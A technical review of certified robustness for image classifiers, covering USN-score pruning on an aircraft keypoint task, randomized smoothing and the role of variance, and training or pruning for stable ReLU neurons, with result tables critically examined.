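Hu and colleagues introduce the small constant only to prevent division by zero, but its size can change the ranking completely. If it is much larger than every squared bias, the denominator is nearly the same for all neurons in the layer, and the score ranks them by mean squared movement, which would be a sensible but very different rule.

### Which neurons stay?

Hu and colleagues describe the rule in three ways that don't fit together.

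According to the abstract, the method "removes neurons with low USN and retains those with high USN". If USN means the value of the metrics, this keeps the neurons that change most. The description makes more sense if "high USN" means that a neuron is very unbiased and very smooth, and so has low metrics.

In the main text, a high score identifies channels for removal, and the steadiest neurons stay.

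The algorithm does the reverse. For a pruning ratio ρ, it sets a threshold that only the highest-scoring share ρ of channels can reach, and keeps those channels. With ρ = 0.2, it keeps the top-scoring fifth and removes the rest. The text treats ρ as the share to remove, so the comparison in the algorithm is probably the wrong way round. Still, the meaning of every pruned result depends on which version the code followed.

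We can't determine how well founded these metrics are by reasoning about which rule should work. *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) had already based a pruning method on keeping neurons' on/off states stable. But when *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) tested removing the 20% most sensitive features, accuracy fell by 9 points and robustness against attacks fell by 3.

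Another term in the training loss is meant to separate the channels worth keeping from the rest. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving its mass. The target distribution gives a weight of 1/d to each channel in the top-scoring share ρ and zero to the others. These weights add up to about ρ, but Hu and colleagues' definition of the Wasserstein distance requires them to add up to 1. Dividing each weight by the total fixes this, except when ρ = 0, because the total is then zero.

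### The aircraft experiment

The verifier ModelVerification.jl checked every test image, so the experiment doesn't rely on the theorem. Hu and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger ResNet18 on the aircraft images for 200 epochs, with random brightness shifts of up to 1 (out of 255) and contrast changes of up to 1%. They gradually removed channels during training, then tested the networks on brightness shifts of up to 5 and contrast changes of up to 5%.

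An image counts as verified if every predicted keypoint provably stays within one pixel of its predicted position on the unperturbed image. That original prediction may be wrong, so the reported "verification accuracy" is not certified accuracy.

All 50 scores for the seven-layer network are multiples of 1/154, to within rounding, which suggests a test set of 154 images. The table converts the scores to numbers of images. The pruned networks that used the USN score also used the Wasserstein term.

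| Channels removed | Rule | Brightness ±2 | Brightness ±5 | Contrast ±1% | Contrast ±2% | Contrast ±5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 151 | 146 | 152 | 152 | 147 |
| 10% | Random | 147 | 139 | 151 | 144 | 124 |
| 10% | USN | 150 | 143 | 151 | 147 | 138 |
| 20% | Random | 151 | 141 | 151 | 148 | 143 |
| 20% | USN | 152 | 146 | 153 | 150 | 149 |
| 30% | Random | 147 | 142 | 149 | 147 | 144 |
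| 30% | USN | 151 | 144 | 149 | 148 | 145 |

The comparison with random pruning is the best evidence for the method. At equal pruning ratios, the USN network was ahead in 13 of 15 tests and tied in the other two. Its largest lead was 14 images, at 10% pruning and the strongest contrast change. But the 15 tests involve only three pairs of networks, so one unusually weak randomly pruned network could account for several of the leads.

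The advantage almost disappears against the unpruned network. Removing 20% of the channels changed the five results by +1, 0, +1, −2 and +2 images. Removing 10% made all five worse, by between 1 and 9 images. Removing 30% left one result unchanged and lowered the other four. Hu and colleagues conclude that removing high-variance neurons "consistently improves" verification accuracy over unpruned and randomly pruned baselines, but these results don't support the claim for the unpruned baseline.

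Hu and colleagues suggest that results fall at 10% pruning because light pruning leaves too many unstable neurons. But the unpruned network should have even more of them, and it did better. Differences between training runs could easily explain why results fall at 10%, recover at 20% and fall again at 30%. The paper reports one result for each setting and no repeated runs, so there is no way to tell. Even with the same networks, testing on a different set of 154 photographs would typically change a score near 97% by about two images.

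The results without the Wasserstein term are weaker.

| Channels removed by USN score, no Wasserstein term | Brightness ±2 | Brightness ±5 | Contrast ±1% | Contrast ±2% | Contrast ±5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 148 | 146 | 150 | 148 | 145 |
| 20% | 149 | 144 | 148 | 149 | 144 |
| 30% | 147 | 140 | 150 | 145 | 128 |

None of these three networks beat the unpruned one in any test. Across the five tests combined, pruning with the USN score gave 32 more verified images than random pruning at a ratio of 10%, the same number at 20%, and 19 fewer at 30%. The comparison may not be like-for-like, because the randomly pruned networks may have been trained with the Wasserstein term. Still, much of the advantage could come from that term and little from the score.

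In the 20% row, the verifier proved 148 images robust to contrast changes of up to 1% and 149 robust to changes of up to 2%. Apart from the effect of clipped pixels, a proof for the larger range also covers the smaller one. At least one image therefore seems to have passed the 2% test but failed the 1% test, so a difference of one image can come from the verifier alone.

### Do high USN values go with poor certification?

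The experiment offers one rough check of the claim that USN values indicate certifiability. Hu and colleagues plot both metrics for the fourth-layer channels of three seven-layer networks: one with ordinary training, one with the USN penalties but no pruning, and one with both. The values were highest in the network with the penalties but no pruning. Pruning lowered them to about the level of ordinary training.

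The unpruned network has the highest USN values in the plot, and it appears to be the same unpruned network as in the results table. If so, it had 748 of 770 cases verified over the five tests, and the best pruned network had 750, even though their USN values differed greatly.

This comparison covers only one pair of networks and one layer. The test also left little room for a difference to appear, since the unpruned network failed on at most 8 images in any column. A stricter tolerance might show a difference between the networks. Rescaling could also account for part of the gap in the metrics.

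The penalties are meant to lower these two metrics, so it is odd that they coincided with higher values. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the excess of neurons that robust training produces. Whatever the cause, the higher values suggest that the network did not take the rescaling shortcut.

The network with ordinary training would have been the most informative to verify. It had low USN values without any training for robustness, so its result could have shown whether low values are enough for certified robustness. Hu and colleagues state that their pruned network is more robust than this one, but they give no verification result for the ordinarily trained network.

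For ResNet18, the unpruned network predicted the most keypoints correctly but took much longer to verify than the pruned networks. Random pruning and USN pruning shortened verification by similar amounts, so the speedup probably comes from having fewer channels, regardless of which ones are removed. However, USN pruning preserved more correct keypoints than random pruning. The score may therefore help to choose channels that can be removed without making a network much less accurate, even if USN values don't predict certification.

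## How does variance matter when the certificate comes from random sampling?

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier by running it on many noisy copies of an input. The certified radius depends directly on how much the output margin varies under that noise, so variance has a firmer theoretical role here than in worst-case verification. However, this link doesn't extend to the variance of hidden neurons.

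### From noisy copies to a guarantee

The method starts with an ordinary network, called the base classifier. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, records the class that the base classifier predicts, and repeats this with fresh noise to find the most common prediction. (In this section σ is the noise level, not a neuron's standard deviation.) The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier is most likely to predict under the noise.

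Let p be the probability of that class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above ½, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation of Euclidean length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. When σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16 for p = 0.99.

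These radii can be compared with the pixel limits in earlier sections. If each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image moves by at most 2/255, the total Euclidean movement is at most 0.43, so a radius of 0.64 covers all these perturbations. A limit of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 means p must be above 0.9997.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would lose votes fastest as the input moves. Among all classifiers with the same p, this is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the movement. After a movement of length t, its probability of choosing the original class is

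Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a movement of 0.3 lowers this probability to 0.75, and a movement of 0.64 lowers it to 0.5. For any other classifier with the same p, the same movement leaves the probability at least as high. The bound is tight because the linear classifier changes its answer at R, so p alone can't justify a larger radius.

The argument doesn't depend on the base classifier's architecture, so smoothing works on networks that most verifiers can't come close to handling. Cohen and colleagues certified a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet. Its certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and, with more noise, 12% at a radius of 3.

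### What is random

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates a lower bound from samples. Cohen and colleagues guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies, then count how often it wins among 100,000 new ones. A standard confidence limit for proportions turns the count into a lower bound on p that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001. If the class wins 90,000 times, the lower bound is about 0.897, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.64 to 0.63.

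The 99.9% confidence level refers to this sampling. If the lower bound on p is correct, the certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, including those an attacker would choose. The theorem behind the USN metrics, by contrast, leaves out a share of the perturbations. Smoothing carries a small risk of a false certificate, so on average up to ten of 10,000 test images could have an invalid radius.

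Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 3.8σ.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the base network may still be easy to fool. To keep the guarantee, a deployed system must therefore classify each input by a vote over noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, but only 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100 noisy copies. With 100 copies, the vote was too close to call on 12% of images, and the classifier gave no answer for them.

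### The radius as a signal-to-noise ratio

Suppose there are two classes, and the margin under noise has a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The correct class wins whenever the margin is positive, so p = Φ(m/s). Substituting this into the radius gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(m/s)) = σm/s.

The radius is the noise level σ times the margin's signal-to-noise ratio, m/s. At σ = 0.5, a margin with m = 1.28 and s = 1 gives a radius of 0.64. Reducing s to 0.55 with the same mean raises p from 0.9 to 0.99 and the radius to 1.16.

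The formula is exact for a linear classifier with margin w·x + b. The margin has mean w·x + b and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so σ cancels and the radius is (w·x + b) / ‖w‖₂, the distance from x to the decision boundary.

For other classifiers, the formula gives only an estimate, which can be too high. In the earlier two-neuron network, with inputs of 1 and 0.8 and noise of σ = 0.5, the margin has a mean of 1.41 and a standard deviation of 0.85, so the formula gives a radius of 0.83. But the margin is positive in 94.4% of draws, which certifies a radius of only 0.79. A certificate of 0.83 would be false, because the smoothed classifier changes its prediction when x₂ falls by slightly less than 0.80.

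Chebyshev's inequality gives a safe version that doesn't assume a Gaussian margin. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, use it to bound p, and with two classes the bound is

p ≥ 1 − s²/m².

In the example, this gives p ≥ 0.63 and a radius of 0.17, less than a quarter of the radius certified by counting votes. Variance is therefore a poor substitute for the vote count, even in this setting, where the theory uses variance directly.

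Hidden neurons affect the radius only through the votes. A hidden neuron whose outgoing weights are zero can vary by any amount without changing p. Summing neurons' variances, as the USN smooth metric does, also doesn't account for whether their changes cancel in the margin.

### Reducing variance with ensembles

Horváth and colleagues reduce the variance by averaging the class scores of k networks with the same architecture and training method but different random seeds. In their model, the margin's variance has one part that comes from the noise and another that comes from the training seed. Averaging multiplies each part by

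(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k,

where ζ is that part's correlation between networks. If ζ is 0, ten networks have a tenth of the variance of one. If ζ is 1, averaging achieves nothing.

Once a network is trained, only the noise part determines s. The seed part raises or lowers the network's mean margin, so averaging protects against an unlucky seed but doesn't raise the mean margin overall.

If ζ were 0.5 for the noise part, an ensemble of three networks would cut the variance by a third and raise the radius by 22%. An unlimited number of networks would raise it by only 41%. This fits the finding that ensembles of three to five networks give most of the possible improvement.

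Horváth and colleagues fitted the model to 50 small residual networks at one randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image. Going from one network to 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%. Drawing 50 times as many noisy copies for a single network raised it by only 28%, because extra samples improve the estimate of p but don't change p itself.

They then certified 500 CIFAR-10 test images using 110-layer networks and σ = 0.5. Gaussian training adds noise to the training images, Consistency also penalises differences between the predictions for noisy copies of the same image, and SmoothAdv adds adversarial attacks during training.

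| Training method | Networks | Average radius | Certified at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
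| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

Each image accounts for 0.2 percentage points, so at a radius of 0.5 Gaussian training gains 38 images from averaging, while SmoothAdv loses one. The two methods that already train for steadier answers under noise have less to gain from averaging, as we would expect if variance is what matters.

The larger size of ensembles is less likely to explain their improvement, because with Gaussian training, an ensemble of three 20-layer networks had a larger average radius than one 110-layer network, despite having only 47% of its parameters. This is fairly good evidence that lower margin variance increases certified radii, but we can infer little from it about the variance of any particular hidden neuron.

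### Variance in the estimate

*The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) connects variance to the Lipschitz constant through the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its variance under the noise is at most σ²L². The margin's standard deviation s is therefore at most σL, so the estimate σm/s is never below m/L. A small Lipschitz constant guarantees low variance, but the converse does not hold.

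Their main concern is the variance of the samples, which determines how far the lower bound on a class's average score must sit below the observed average. In the usual vote, each noisy copy gives a class either 0 or 1. The alternative is to average scores between 0 and 1, which often vary less. Both choices have a cost:

- Suppose the correct class's score alternates between 0.49 and 0.51, and the higher score wins. The vote flips between 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.25, while the score has a variance of 0.0001. With 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, their confidence bound subtracts 0.021 from the average vote but only 0.002 from the average score.
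- Suppose the score alternates between 0.59 and 0.61. The correct class now wins every vote, so the estimate of p is 1. Averaging the scores gives only 0.6, which throws most of the radius away.

Delattre and colleagues use a small first sample to choose, for each image, how sharply to convert scores into votes, and a second sample to certify the result. They tested this on an existing model that removes noise from the image before classifying it. With the best of three noise levels, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 58.25% to 60.22% at a radius of 0.5, and from 29.91% to 32.35% at a radius of 1. On ImageNet it rose from 51.55% to 53.85% at a radius of 1 and didn't change at 1.5. The base network was the same throughout, so no measure of its hidden neurons could have predicted these gains.

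The treatment of the other classes matters as well. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) assumes that a single rival gets all the remaining votes. If the runner-up's probability q is known, the radius is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With p = 0.45, q = 0.15 and σ = 0.5, this formula gives a radius of 0.23, while the simpler one certifies nothing. However, it needs a confidence limit for every class, and dividing the allowed risk among ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes each limit looser. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) pool the rarely chosen classes so that fewer limits are needed. They argue that tighter limits still don't fully explain why smoothed classifiers resist attacks beyond their certified radii, and they examine the base classifier's local Lipschitz constant as a further explanation.

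### Tracking covariance through the layers

Hidden-layer variance plays a more direct part in the work of Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh, in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*. Their training method computes a mean and a covariance matrix for each layer, starting from the known noise at the input, instead of running many noisy copies. At the output, it calculates the margin's variance as

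s² = variance of the top score + variance of the runner-up − 2 × their covariance.

The training loss then penalises any image for which σm/s is below a target.

Tracking the variance exactly would require the covariance between every pair of pixels in every layer. Zhen and colleagues avoid this by keeping one covariance matrix across channels for each layer and enlarging it to allow for correlation between pixels. The estimate gets looser with depth. In an 18-layer network, the tracked value was 5% above the sampled one at layer 1 (0.256 vs. 0.243) and 70% above it at layer 17 (1.208 vs. 0.712).

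At each ReLU, Zhen and colleagues use the covariance before the ReLU as an upper bound on the covariance after it. This bound is valid for one neuron but can fail for combinations of neurons. Suppose two pre-activations are z and −z, with z drawn from a standard normal distribution. Their sum is always zero, but after the ReLUs the sum is |z|, which has a variance of 0.36. The tracked covariance can therefore underestimate the margin's variance. This doesn't invalidate the reported certificates, because they computed those by sampling after training.

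Training with covariance tracking gave an average certified radius of 0.543 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.491 for Gaussian training and 0.726 for MACER, a method that maximises the radius using noisy copies of each input. On ImageNet at the same noise level, its radius was slightly larger than MACER's (0.560 vs. 0.553). It trained about five times as fast as MACER on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times as fast on ImageNet. Covariance tracking is thus a usable training signal, but the experiments don't test whether networks with lower hidden-layer variance have larger radii.

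Estimated radii can't replace sampling in certification, because an overestimate gives a guarantee that may not hold. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) compared predicted radii with sampled ones for three networks at two noise levels. The prediction was too high for 19–23% of test images, and on those images it was off by 27–37% on average. Such predictions might still help to decide which images are worth certifying.

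### The trouble with average certified radius

Much of this research reports the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using this metric.

The earlier example of a network that gives every image the same answer shows why. Only the number of samples limits its radius, and it is right on half of a balanced two-class test set. With σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, its average radius is half of 3.8, or 1.9. A classifier that gets every image right with p = 0.9 has an average radius of at most 1.28. With 100 samples, the second classifier has a slightly larger average radius than the first, 0.756 compared with 0.750, so the ranking can depend on the number of samples.

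The average also rises with progress on easy images. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. In terms of the signal-to-noise ratio, a network can improve its average by making the margin steadier on images where it is already safe, while failing on difficult ones.

Sun and colleagues find this pattern in published training methods. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. CAT-RS, which treats easy and hard images differently, had the best average among the earlier methods.

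| Training method | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The last method deliberately exploits the metric. It drops hard images during training, shows easy ones more often, and searches for noise that makes the base classifier fail. Accuracy does improve at large radii, so the average isn't meaningless, but it hides a loss of more than nine points at radius 0. The three changes don't contribute equally to this loss. At σ = 0.25, dropping hard images alone left accuracy at radius 0 almost unchanged (81.3% to 81.2%) and raised it at the larger radii, while searching for harmful noise alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 to 76.7%.

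A hidden-layer measure that correlates with average radius could therefore be tracking confidence on the easiest images. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting how p is distributed over the test set. If one network has a larger share of images than another above every value of p from 0.5 to 1, it is better at every radius for the same noise level, whatever the sampling budget. Gaussian training certifies more images than CAT-RS at radii of 0 and 0.25 but fewer from 0.5 upwards, so neither method meets this condition.

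## Does training or pruning for stable neurons raise certified accuracy?

Training or pruning for stable neurons usually raises certified accuracy if the verifier was running out of time on the original network. Accuracy under attack tends to stay the same or fall, so the gain comes mostly from easier proofs. If proofs were already easy, training or pruning this way can lower certified accuracy because the network classifies fewer images correctly.

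The experiments behind these findings deliberately reduce the number of unstable neurons, but each also changes something else. All of them use image classifiers and allow each pixel's value to change by up to ε. The largest network has 17 million parameters.

### Ways to stabilise a neuron

A direct approach is to penalise instability during training. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a ReLU stability (RS) loss, which for each neuron is

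−tanh(1 + l·u),

where l and u are the neuron's pre-activation bounds and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable, so the loss is near −1 for a clearly stable neuron and near 1 for a very unstable one. In the earlier two-neuron example at ε = 0.5, it is −1.00 for z₁ and −0.04 for z₂.

The loss contains information that a count of unstable neurons leaves out, since −l·u equals the neuron's largest relaxation error times the width of its interval. Like that error, the loss depends on how the weights are scaled. Rescaling a neuron's bounds from ±2.5 to ±0.25 lowers its loss from 1.00 to −0.73 but leaves the neuron unstable.

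*Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* proposes a normalised version, NRSLoss, for networks with batch normalisation:

−tanh(1 + l·u / γ²).

Here γ is the scale that batch normalisation learns for the neuron's channel. If γ and the learned shift both shrink by a factor of ten, so do l and u, and the loss stays the same. The method also blocks the penalty's gradients to γ, so that the penalty doesn't disturb batch normalisation.

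In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) also increase neuron stability to help verifiers handle larger networks. One of their methods, bias shaping, stabilises unstable neurons by changing their biases during training, according to *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). In *Understanding and Enhancing Neural Network Verification Performance*, Xu (2024) combines training for stability with a verifier that stabilises neurons during the proof.

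Shifting a neuron's bias to make it stable can raise or lower the margin, depending on the direction of the shift. In the two-neuron example, z₂ ranges from −0.8 to 1.2 over the perturbation set. Subtracting 1.2 from its bias keeps the neuron off and raises the lowest margin from 0.6 to 0.8. Adding 0.8 keeps it on but reduces the lowest margin to −0.2, so the network is no longer robust. Neither altered network has an unstable neuron. Further training might restore the margin, but it would also change the other weights.

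Liu and colleagues' own method, neuron behaviour consistency, doesn't use bounds. For each training image x, a gradient search looks for an allowed image x′ that disturbs the network most. The training loss then penalises low cosine similarity,

z(x)·z(x′) / (‖z(x)‖ ‖z(x′)‖),

where z is the vector of a hidden layer's pre-activations. Layers with fewer neurons get more weight, and a further term keeps the output probabilities for x and x′ close together.

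Cosine similarity replaces the share of neurons that keep their on/off state, because that share has no useful gradient, but it tracks the share only loosely. In the two-neuron example, moving the inputs to (0.5, 1.3) switches off one of the two neurons, z₂, but the similarity is still 0.86. Adding a third neuron with a constant value of 10 would raise it to 0.995.

Pruning removes individual weights or whole channels. If the intervals entering a layer stay the same, removing a weight can only shrink the IBP radius |W|r. The most common method, iterative magnitude pruning, trains a network, deletes the weights closest to zero, resets the rest to their initial values and trains again.

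Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, replace some ReLUs with linear functions instead of removing weights. They start from an adversarially trained network and look for neurons that are unstable on many images but have little influence on the output. Each chosen neuron then computes az + b instead of relu(z), with its own learned a and b. A verifier doesn't need to relax or split this linear function. Pruning a neuron is the special case where a and b are both zero.

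### Faster proofs and more proofs

The table compares networks before and after each intervention. For neuron behaviour consistency, "before" is a separate network with ordinary adversarial training.

| Intervention | Data and ε | Unstable neurons | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS loss | MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 91.6% → 94.3% | 98.9% → 98.7% | 95.1% → 95.1% |
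| RS loss | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 45.5% → 45.9% | 64.6% → 61.1% | 51.6% → 49.9% |
| RS loss | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 7.1% → 20.3% | 50.7% → 40.5% | 31.3% → 26.8% |
| Behaviour consistency | MNIST, 0.2 | 90% → 31% | 0.2% → 46.3% | 99.3% → 99.0% | 95.5% → 96.0% |
| Behaviour consistency | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58% → 20% | 9.0% → 39.0% | 75.5% → 64.9% | 64.5% → 57.8% |
| Grafting half the neurons | MNIST, 0.1 | 31% → 6% | 0.1% → 82.3% | 99.3% → 98.7% | 97.1% → 92.7% |
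| Grafting half the neurons | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16% → 5% | 37.4% → 50.4% | 80.0% → 74.1% | 62.2% → 58.8% |
| Pruning channels | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | – | 1.5% → 26.0% | 82.4% → 56.9% | 68.6% → 49.6% |

The pruning experiments plot an unstable share that generally falls as more weights go, but give no figures for it.

The rows come from different set-ups, so only comparisons within a row are safe:

- Xiao and colleagues used two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, and gave the mixed integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues 120 seconds per image.
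- Liu and colleagues' two rows come from networks with 2.0 and 2.5 million parameters. They ran α,β-CROWN for up to 120 seconds on each of 1,000 MNIST images and 180 seconds on each of 200 CIFAR-10 images.
- Chen and colleagues used a seven-layer network for MNIST and a four-layer one for CIFAR-10. They ran α,β-CROWN for up to 300 seconds on each of 1,000 images.
- The pruning experiments used a seven-layer convolutional network, and ran β-CROWN for up to 300 seconds on each of 200 images.

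Certified accuracy rose in every row, and the largest gains came where the verifier had proved almost nothing before. The RS loss had the smallest effect on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the verifier had already reached a result for most images.

Training for stable neurons can speed up verification without raising certified accuracy much. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, the RS loss cut the average solving time from 21.8 to 13.5 seconds but added only 0.4 points of certified accuracy. A version that computed its training bounds with plain interval arithmetic left 170 unstable neurons and cut the time to 6.3 seconds, but its certified accuracy was 44.4%, lower than without the RS loss. Its ordinary accuracy had fallen to 57.8%.

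On MNIST the speed-ups were larger, between 4 and 13 times. Xiao and colleagues also trained six MNIST networks that differed only in the weight on the RS loss. The network with the largest weight had 16% as many unstable neurons as the one trained without that loss, and the verifier ran 65 times as fast on it. Its ordinary accuracy was one percentage point lower.

Average verification time can also rise when certified accuracy improves. When Chen and colleagues grafted 30% of the neurons in a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy rose from 1.3% to 27.3%, but average verification time also rose, from 122 to 160 seconds. They explain that the bounds on the original network were so loose for some images that the verifier stopped early without a result. Counterexamples also lower the average because an attack can find them quickly, so a fragile network may look easy to verify.

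### Is the network more robust?

Xiao and colleagues report how many images the verifier proved robust and for how many it found an adversarial example, along with the results of a separate attack. Together, these results give a range that must contain the true robust accuracy.

| Setting | Without RS loss | With RS loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.6–94.5% | 94.3–94.4% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 86.5–90.7% | 89.8–90.0% |
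| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 78.0–83.8% | 80.7–81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 45.5–50.2% | 45.9–47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 7.1–31.3% | 20.3–22.7% |

In all five settings, the range with the RS loss lies inside the range without it. The penalty therefore let the verifier settle more cases, but the results don't establish that any of the networks became more robust. In the last row, certified accuracy nearly tripled, but the upper limit on robust accuracy fell by more than eight points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain in certified accuracy mainly to faster verification.

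The first behaviour-consistency row of the earlier table is an even clearer case. Liu and colleagues trained that MNIST network in four ways, and all four versions had between 95.5% and 96.1% accuracy under a 100-step attack. The version trained with their own method had a certified accuracy of 46.3%, while the other three had 2.3% or less. The four networks were probably about equally robust, but only theirs was reasonably easy to certify.

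Grafting and pruning lowered accuracy under attack by 3 to 19 points in every table row that reports them. The resulting networks are probably less robust than the originals, but the verifier can prove much more of the robustness they have.

Liu and colleagues report one comparison that does suggest a gain in true robustness. They fine-tuned a small CIFAR-10 network with the RS loss and with their own behaviour-consistency loss, and adjusted both so that ordinary accuracy was 75.0%. At ε = 2/255, the network trained with the RS loss kept only 26.4% accuracy under attack, while the other had a certified accuracy of 33.0%. Because accuracy under attack is an upper limit on certified accuracy, this is strong evidence that the second network is more robust, though the proofs covered only 200 images. Neuron stability may not be the reason, since training with the behaviour-consistency loss also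 involves finding harmful inputs and keeping the network's outputs close on them, much as the adversarial training method TRADES does.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so a penalty that makes proofs easier can still do harm if it lowers ordinary accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained their smallest CIFAR-10 network for ε = 8/255 and verified it at four perturbation sizes. Behaviour consistency made proofs easier, but the network's ordinary accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 62.8% with adversarial training.

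| ε in verification | Unstable, adversarial training | Unstable, behaviour consistency | Certified, adversarial training | Certified, behaviour consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 23.8% | 8.4% | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| 4/255 | 60.0% | 19.5% | 17.0% | 31.0% |
| 6/255 | 84.1% | 32.0% | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| 8/255 | 94.2% | 42.3% | 0.5% | 7.5% |

Behaviour consistency reduced the number of unstable neurons at every perturbation size, but at 2/255 it lowered certified accuracy by seven points. The verifier could already handle most of the adversarially trained network's images at that size, so the extra stability made up for the lost accuracy only at larger sizes.

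Similarly, grafting too many neurons can lower certified accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' four-layer CIFAR-10 network, grafting 80% of the neurons instead of 50% cut the share of unstable neurons from 5.4% to 1.9%. But ordinary accuracy fell from 74.1% to 61.2%, and certified accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.4%.

Grafting half the neurons nevertheless gave about three points more certified accuracy and 16 points more ordinary accuracy than the certified training method auto-LiRPA on the same architecture, and training took 1.1 hours instead of 16.3. Newer certified training does better. For example, the MTL-IBP network mentioned earlier reached 66% certified accuracy at the same ε.

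Pruning a network during certified training does not seem to lower ordinary accuracy. The pruning paper's best-known result is a gain of 8.2 points in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 43.0% to 51.2%. The abstract attributes this gain to standard training, but the introduction correctly attributes it to certified training. The results table reports the gain for networks trained with auto-LiRPA and includes no networks with standard training.

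Ordinary accuracy rose by almost as much, from 54.1% to 62.2%. The verifier certified 79% of the correctly classified images before pruning and 82% afterwards. If that share had stayed at 79%, the higher ordinary accuracy would still have added 6.4 of the 8.2 points of certified accuracy. So most of the gain came from classifying more images correctly, unlike the gains from the other interventions.

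The comparison also favored the pruned network. The experimenters pruned and retrained 16 times, verified the network from every round and reported the round with the highest certified accuracy. They chose that round using the same 200 images as the final result, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too high.

### Did stability cause the gain?

Sparsity can make proofs easier even when the number of unstable neurons barely changes. Xiao and colleagues began with an adversarially trained MNIST network that had about 1,518 unstable neurons, and added one change at a time. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights reduced this to 505 and brought certified accuracy to 82.2%. Setting every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero then reduced the number of unstable neurons only to 503, but it raised certified accuracy to 89.1% and cut the average solving time from 22.0 to 11.7 seconds.

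Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack hardly changed in this last step, so neither they nor stability can explain the seven points. Mixed integer programming is probably faster with fewer nonzero weights, which would explain them. Chen and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect with a different verifier. Combining grafting with small-weight pruning raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 52.5%, even though the share of unstable neurons rose slightly, from 5.4% to 5.9%. Gains from pruning guided by USN scores could have the same explanation, since it also removes weights.

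Networks with similar numbers of unstable neurons can have very different certified accuracy. Liu and colleagues combined their loss with three other training methods on the larger MNIST network, with the following results at ε = 0.3.

| Training | Stable neurons | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour consistency alone | 52.5% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 0.0% |
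| With TRADES | 51.8% | 99.0% | 92.4% | 0.0% |
| With adversarial training | 57.4% | 98.9% | 92.3% | 4.4% |
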